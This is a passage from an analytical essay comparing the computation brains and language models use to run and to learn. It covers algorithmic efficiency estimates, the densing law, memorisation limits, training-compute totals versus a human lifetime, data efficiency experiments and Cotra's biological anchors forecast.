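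A count of the model's operations doesn't include this idle time, but estimating the operations from the chip's rated speed would overstate their number about 300-fold for a single request. The idle time also explains why storing weights in 4 bits can make a model respond up to four times as fast without removing any operations.

### How fast the required computation has fallen

Much larger savings have come from better designs, training methods and data. Researchers measure these savings by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance.

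Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the training computation required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 33,000-fold in ten years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated efficiency gains from the falling prices of open models, adjusting for cheaper hardware.

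Two other studies trained their own models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared modern Transformers with older designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs with text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 to measure how much each had contributed to progress.

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on AI progress, also made a personal estimate that includes training after pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, and got a much higher number.

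| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from experiments | Training, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, original estimate | Training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | Running open models | About 3-fold |
| Ho, at Epoch AI | All training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |
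| MIRI | Matching an existing model | 16- to 60-fold |

There are reasons to doubt the high estimates. A reader objected that MIRI's result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If so, matching them would be unusually easy. Ho also points out that tenfold progress each year implies a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

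Better data may account for much of the gap. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data cut the required computation 12-fold, while better model design cut it 3.7-fold. But they trained only small models, and they expect data quality to matter less for large ones.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Model size may explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

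Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they use as the training compute of a notable model in 2023, gave the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted contributed 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total came from the first two changes. Their benefit depends on scale, so a small model trained with the same methods would gain far less.

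Ho notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOPs while the extrapolated curves extend to 10²³, and that the pattern might change between those scales.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues measured progress in parameters instead of training computation. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to predict how many parameters a reference model would need to match any given model's test scores. Dividing that number by the model's actual number of parameters gives its "capability density":

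density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The "densing law" is the finding that the highest density among open models has grown exponentially. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that the published version covers 51 models and finds that density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, which is nearly 11-fold growth per year.

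Since a dense model's FLOPs per token depend on its number of parameters, the computation needed to run a model of a given ability would fall just as fast. Part of this saving comes from using more computation in training. Developers now train small models on far more text, even though a larger model could reach the same performance with less training computation, because small models take less computation to run. Density also depends on test scores, which developers can raise by training on material that resembles the tests.

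### Distance from an old method

All these figures compare a new method with an old one. Like a comparison between a brain and a machine, they can show that one of the two is wasteful, but not how close the other is to the minimum computation needed.

Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers of the same scale, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

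Efficiency gains have come so often that it would be surprising if current models were the first with no wasted computation left to remove. But we can't tell from this trend how much waste is left or when the gains will end.

### Why the savings don't multiply

Combining these methods would save less than the product of their separate savings, for several reasons. If pruning halves the computation, 4-bit weights cut the data fourfold and better training gives another factor of three, the total would be less than 24.

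Improvements often overlap, so together they yield less than the product of their separate gains. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models have separate gains that multiply to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Patel and Han concluded that gains from data and from model design are mostly independent, but their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to about 44-fold, while the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

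Compression methods also exploit the same redundancy, so using one leaves less for the others. A network can tolerate losing some weights, or rounding them, because other weights compensate for the errors. After pruning, each remaining weight matters more, so rounding it does more damage.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that models with low-bit weights tend to write longer reasoning, which can offset part of the saving per token. If 4-bit weights cut the resources used per token to a quarter but the model writes 30% more tokens, the resources used per answer fall by a factor of about 3.1 instead of 4.

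The savings apply to different resources, so multiplying them together doesn't give the total reduction in any one resource. Quantization mainly reduces data movement, partial activation reduces the number of operations, and better training methods reduce the computation used in training, which is done once.

### A floor for facts

The best evidence for a minimum concerns memory. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

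The amount of data a network has memorised limits how far it can be compressed. If it has memorised 3.6 random bits per parameter, any method that compresses it to 3 bits per parameter will lose some of that data. But most networks don't use their whole capacity for random data, so this limit may not apply to them.

The number also varies with the network and the training method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in a small Transformer memorising random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reported a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained to adjust a finished model. The 3.6 bits are therefore what one family of models achieved, and a better design might store more.

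In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for signs of such improvement. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure institution opened. If there are about 500 plausible years, the answer takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits to store. Storing the year for 100 million institutions would take 9 × 10⁸ bits, or 250 million parameters at 3.6 bits each.

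Across 100 open models, accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month for models of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by 1.3 points a month, about four times the top of the confidence interval (0.33).

Li's selection of questions may make size look more important than it is. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which removes some cases where a small model recalls more facts than a large one. That filter alone wouldn't hide an improvement over time, so the result is still good evidence that facts are much harder to compress than other abilities.

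However, this lower limit applies to storage, and a stored fact needs no operations until someone asks about it. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token. A model that can search a database needn't store most facts in its weights.

### Reasoning fails first, but improves fastest

Storing facts seems to set the firmest minimum on a network's size, yet compression damages reasoning before it damages factual recall. Removing layers or storing weights with fewer bits lowered scores in competition mathematics much more than scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. From these experiments alone, we might conclude that reasoning, rather than knowledge, requires a large network.

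However, Li argues that newer models need far fewer parameters for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. This suggests that small models can reason well if they learn to do so at that size.

Pruning keeps the original network's method and removes some of its steps, so the results show which parts that method depends on. A model trained from scratch can learn a different method that uses fewer parts, so the collapse of reasoning in a pruned model is weak evidence about the minimum computation needed for reasoning. The multiple-choice tests may also make factual knowledge seem more robust to pruning than it is, since they ask mostly about well-known facts and include the right answer among the options.

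### Why a small solution may need a large search

If a small network can do the job, it seems wasteful to train a large one. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin offered an explanation called the lottery-ticket hypothesis. They experimented on networks that recognise small pictures:

1. They gave a network random starting weights and trained it.
2. They deleted the weights that had ended up smallest.
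3. They reset the surviving weights to their original starting values.
4. They trained the smaller network again.

Frankle and Carbin found that networks with 10 to 20% of the original weights, or even fewer, could match the full network's accuracy. But when they gave the remaining weights new random starting values, the small networks learned more slowly and did worse. They suggested that training a large network works well because a few of the vast number of small networks inside it happen to start with suitable values. On this view, a larger network is more likely to contain such a small network because it contains more small networks overall.

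At first, the method didn't reduce the amount of training, because it had to train the full network to find out which weights to keep. It also failed on larger networks unless it reset the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, so those networks needed some training as a whole before a small part could be trained successfully on its own. Later methods avoid training the full network by keeping most connections at zero throughout training and regularly replacing the least useful connections with new ones.

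Recent experiments on language models support the idea that a small network's performance depends on how it was pruned. Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared versions of LLaMA-2-7B with 99% of their weights deleted. The version pruned in stages had a perplexity of 46 (lower is better). Versions pruned all at once and then retrained with one of the better recovery methods had perplexities of 92 or 160, depending on how the researchers chose the first cuts. All of them had the same number of remaining weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. Pruning all at once and retraining failed to find a better solution that a network of that size could hold.

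Something similar may happen in the brain, since children grow more synapses than they keep. In both cases, learning something may require much more capacity than using it afterwards.

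## Does the cost of learning change the comparison?

The comparisons so far have mostly left out the computation that brains and models use to learn. Including it changes the comparison, because a trained language model can use fewer operations per word than a brain, but training one takes far more operations and text than a person uses while growing up.

### A lifetime and a training run

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs by the age of thirty. Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOPs.

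Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, counting the forward and backward passes. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Epoch AI has estimated training compute for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B and, in a later summary, for Grok 4. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

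| Model | Training FLOPs | Thirty-year lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | Nearly 1,000 |

Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest run of 2026 slightly higher, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, and thinks it was probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. These are outsiders' estimates, but the one for GPT-6 Astra fits what is known about the hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s each, 100,000 GPUs would take 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, to perform 10²⁷ FLOPs.

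The largest training runs use about 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years. They still use about ten times as much if the brain's computation is at the top of Carlsmith's range.

The energy gap is larger, and it doesn't depend on how many FLOPs a synaptic event counts as. Nesov gives 140 kilowatts for a 72-GPU rack of the relevant type. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs use about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules in four months. A 20-watt brain uses 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules in thirty years, 100,000 times less.

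### How many words does each learn from?

Someone who hears 10 million words a year until the age of 20, and from the age of eight also reads for an hour a day at 240 words a minute, would take in about 260 million words. Even if people talked to them at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, they would hear only 1.4 billion words by the age of 20.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would use about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or about 144 trillion tokens. That is nearly half of the 300 trillion tokens of public human text that Epoch AI estimates exist. The table converts tokens to words at 1.3 tokens per word.

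| Learner | Words | Compared with the typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20, typical | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Person aged 20, hearing speech all day | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 5 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 44,000 |
| Model trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs (2026) | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 420,000 |

One objection is that people don't learn only from words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the two optic nerves carried about 10¹⁵ bytes. The largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so he concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data. At LeCun's two bytes per token, the 2026 model's training text comes to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which reduces the ratio to about four.

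Vision can't explain most of the difference, though. Successive moments of sight are nearly identical, so there is less to learn from them than their size in bytes suggests. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well.

A better objection is that the model and the person don't learn the same things. A large language model can answer questions about law, chemistry and obscure towns in dozens of languages, which nobody could learn from 260 million words. The gap in the table is therefore an upper estimate of how much worse the model is at learning from text. A fair test would give both the same amount of text and examine them on the same skills.

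### What should each side be charged for?

A newborn brain already benefits from evolution, as a new model does from earlier research. People who think the brain learns efficiently tend to count only the learning within one lifetime, while their opponents also want to count the evolution that came before it.

Evolution is by far the largest computation that could be counted as part of the brain's learning. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOPs, mostly in very small animals such as worms. If all of that is counted, the brain took 10¹⁴ times as much computation to produce as GPT-6 Astra.

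But a person inherits very little of this directly. The genome is more like the code that defines a network and its training method. It is far too small to specify the brain's wiring, so it can't contain anything like a trained network's weights. Evolution also shaped bodies and immune systems over those generations, and most of the worms were not our ancestors.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes mostly disagrees with people who think the genome contains intricate machinery that programmers would struggle to reproduce. He expects that a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. If he is right, the total computation evolution used reflects how inefficiently it searched rather than how much searching the design required.

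AI research is the machine's counterpart to evolution, and human brains did that research. If 10,000 researchers each worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years, their brains performed about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs while working, nearly as many as the training run.

Schooling adds little to the brain's total computation. A teacher who spends 13,000 hours with a class of 20 uses about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs per pupil, or 0.2% of the computation the pupil's own brain does by age thirty.

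Counting the computation that produced culture would add much more, but it would add to the machine's total as well as the person's, because people wrote the text the machine learns from. At three seconds a word, writing 1.1 × 10¹⁴ words would take 3.3 × 10¹⁴ seconds, during which the writers' brains would perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. That is 300 times the computation of the training run, not counting the thinking and experiments behind the text. A person also benefits from other people's writing, but reads only a tiny fraction of it.

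The computation needed to learn a skill could also include the learning of people who train but never become good enough. If 10,000 children study Go seriously for every one who becomes a world champion, the total for producing a champion could include all their lifetimes, or 10²⁸ FLOPs. By contrast, a good training program for a Go-playing network produces a champion almost every time, and its owner can copy the result. Counting the unsuccessful learners makes sense for rare abilities but not for common ones such as talking, which almost every child learns. Even for Go, 10²⁸ FLOPs is too high, because the other 9,999 children learned many other useful things.

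### Failed experiments and generated data

Developers test many ideas on smaller models before they commit to a large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an interview in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said developers want to know the method is right before they spend heavily on it.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of spending at three companies:

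| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Including this spending makes the total 4 to 10 times larger. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, the total would be up to 10²⁸ FLOPs, and probably somewhat less, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, so each dollar buys fewer FLOPs.

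Which of two models used more computation can depend on whether we count only the final training run or all of development. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5.

A company can also avoid experiments by learning from its competitors, which may be why MiniMax's share is higher. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's spending doesn't include what Anthropic spent to make Claude. But Z.ai also trailed the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's, so three companies are too few to establish the pattern.

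Generating training data needn't add much computation. Writing a token takes a third as many FLOPs as training on it, so if a model of the same size wrote all the training text, the total would rise by a third. But if it wrote ten drafts for each one the developers kept, the total would be more than four times that of training alone. Denain and Wu's figures already include this work, so adding it again would count it twice.

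The table shows how the result changes with what each side has to pay for.

| What each side is charged for | Brain | Machine | Machine ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime; the final run | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| One lifetime; the final run and experiments | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 10,000 |
| 10,000 candidates for one expert; the final run and experiments | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 1 |
| One lifetime; a millionth of the final run and experiments | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 0.01 |
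| Evolution; the final run and experiments | 10⁴¹ | 10²⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Evolution on both sides | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 1 |

The right row depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone studying how well a learning method works should compare one human lifetime with the final training run, since both start from a finished design. An employer who wants a million workers should divide the machine's total learning computation by a million, because each new person has to learn everything again while a copy of a model needs no training. If that total is 10²⁸ FLOPs and each copy can do a person's job, the machine uses less learning computation per worker than a person does once there are more than 10,000 copies.

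The last row is the least useful. Human brains designed the machine, so if evolution counts toward the brain's total, it also counts toward the machine's, and 10⁴¹ is so large that it makes every other difference negligible.

### Twenty years or a million

Brains and deep-learning systems also differ in how much computation learning takes compared with later use. Byrnes notes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work, whereas Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy claims that the ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and suggests that different algorithms are just different.

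Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has *N* active parameters, trains on *D* tokens and then handles *T* tokens a year. The ratio is

training ÷ one year's use = 6*ND* ÷ 2*NT* = 3*D* ÷ *T*

Model size cancels out of the ratio between the computation used in training and the computation one copy uses in a year. With 144 trillion training tokens and one copy generating ten tokens a second all year, the ratio is about 1.4 million. A ratio of 300 million would require roughly 200 times as much training text at the same speed.

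A brain uses about the same amount of computation every year and can't take in experience faster than it happens, so its ratio is the number of years it spent learning. The model would have a ratio of 20 only if it learned from about 2 billion tokens, which is close to the most a person could hear by adulthood. The difference in ratios therefore again comes largely from the difference in data.

According to Byrnes, the researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that brains learn from so little data because lives are short. A brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors would have died of other causes long before then.

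The calculation behind this idea uses a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 experiments with a model called Chinchilla. A dense model gets the best result from a fixed amount of training computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter and a person takes in ten tokens a second, reaching that ratio would take 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 6 million years.

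Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this argument but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is far smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills seem to level off sooner than the argument implies, and that the rule may not apply to the cortex at all. His objection about memory weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. He estimates that a person has learned up to 10¹² bits, which would need 250 billion parameters at four bits per parameter. Processing twenty tokens per parameter would still take about 16,000 years.

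### Trading computation for data

A brain uses more computation than the 2026 model on each word it learns from. The brain's total of 10²⁴ FLOPs, divided by 260 million words, is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per word. The model uses about 9 × 10¹², less than 1/400 as much. Much of the brain's computation is for seeing and moving, but even if only a tenth goes toward learning from words, the brain still uses about 40 times as much per word. So brains may learn from less text partly because they use more computation on each word.

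Machines can make the same trade by using larger networks or by going through the text repeatedly. Larger networks learn more from each example, but size alone doesn't help enough. DeepMind fitted this formula to its results, where a lower loss means better predictions:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the last two terms add up to about 0.25. An infinitely large network would make the middle term zero, so it could reach the same loss with about 320 billion tokens, 4.4 times fewer. A later analysis of the same data implies a saving of about seven times. Both savings are far smaller than the factor of 44,000 between a person and Llama 3.

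Repeating training text also helps, up to a point. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. The benefit had faded considerably by 16 passes and was nearly gone by 40.

Developers may soon have to make this trade. Nesov expects training text to run short from 2027. He assumes that developers will make up for the shortage equally with larger models and repeated text. If a run in 2031 has a fifteenth of the text it would ideally use, the model would be √15 ≈ 4 times larger than planned and would be trained on all of the available text about four times. The total computation would stay the same, because four times the parameters offset a fourfold cut in the number of tokens processed.

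Mixture-of-experts models make the data shortage worse because they can need more data even though they save computation. Nesov cites experiments in which using one-eighth of the parameters for each token made training three times as efficient but also tripled the ideal number of tokens per active parameter.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that started in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The training text includes transcribed speech and children's books, and the tests cover grammar and sentence understanding. One test gives the model pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability.

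The best entry in 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it chose the right sentence in about 86% of the grammar pairs. But it scored only about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, where guessing would score 50%.

A machine seems able to learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but these models learned little about the world from those words. A child can also learn from seeing and touching things. None of the 2024 entries that added pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, although pictures should have helped in the same way.

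Despite the low word count, training also took a great deal of computation. Winning models went through their text hundreds of times, and the organisers found a strong relationship between an entry's training FLOPs and its score in 2024. For 2025, they limited entrants to ten passes, since no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

Other researchers have deliberately removed the limit on computation. In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave their models 200 million tokens and looked for the best method regardless of cost:

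- Ordinary training eventually memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. Pulling the weights towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual prevented this.
- Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better than training one very large model.
- Extrapolating to unlimited size and numbers, they estimated that their best method needed 5.17 times less text than ordinary training.
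- A single model an eighth of the size could learn from the whole group and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

The last result matters for the cost of running a model. Extra computation during training needn't make the finished model expensive.

Changing what a network learns to predict may let it benefit from more repetition of the same text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, kept improving for up to about 100 passes through the same text. They did worse than ordinary models when computation was limited, but overtook them when text was scarce and computation was plentiful.

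In 2026 the research company Q Labs turned the problem into an open contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, which allowed 100 million tokens of training text and unlimited computation. Within weeks, a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The group had 3,600 times the 5 million parameters that the Chinchilla rule suggests for 100 million tokens, so each pass through the text took 3,600 times as much computation.

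A tenfold saving is impressive, but it is far short of 44,000-fold. It was also measured on predicting web text with small amounts of training data, and might be different for reasoning or for trillions of tokens. The experiments do show that models need much of their training text only because of how developers choose to train them. While text was plentiful, developers had little reason to use extra computation to make models learn more from each page.

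### Biology as a forecast

Cotra used the lifetime and evolutionary totals to forecast when people would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated each total as an "anchor", a guess at how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She then estimated how quickly chips and algorithms would improve and budgets would grow.

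She gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight and the evolutionary anchor 10%. She gave most of the rest to anchors in between, for which she assumed a network about as powerful as the brain and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much data it would need. Her median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that machines and biology use resources differently, so the amount biology used can't show when AI will arrive. He argued that the brain's 20-watt power use, for example, gave no reason to predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computation required falls as researchers learn more, and a breakthrough could make every anchor irrelevant. He also noted that in 1988 Moravec had used the brain's processing power to predict human-level machines by about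 2010.

Karnofsky replied that he found the anchors most useful for setting rough bounds on the date, not for pinpointing it. That use is easier to defend. If evolution found intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOPs of blind search, a deliberate search should probably need less, though even this assumes that researchers could recreate the conditions that favored intelligence.

By 2026, the lifetime anchor on its own looks like a poor forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Counting back from 10²⁷ at that rate suggests that the largest runs passed 10²⁴ in about 2022, and no human-level AI appeared. Cotra had expected this problem and added several orders of magnitude to the anchor because machines learn less efficiently than brains. This adjustment brings the anchor much closer to the training runs of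 2026, but it was based on judgements about machine learning, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the biological comparison.

The evolutionary anchor looks far too high, at least for some kinds of intellectual work. AI systems produced proofs of major open problems in October and November 2026, when the largest known training runs were about 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would take another 20 years to reach the anchor's 10⁴¹.

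Cotra's forecast also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that it halved about every eight months. The faster progress supports Yudkowsky's point that the computation required depends on what researchers know. But it isn't a reason to ignore computation, because many of the gains from better algorithms appear only in large training runs. The models that now do research-level mathematics also came after a roughly thousandfold increase in training computation since 2022.
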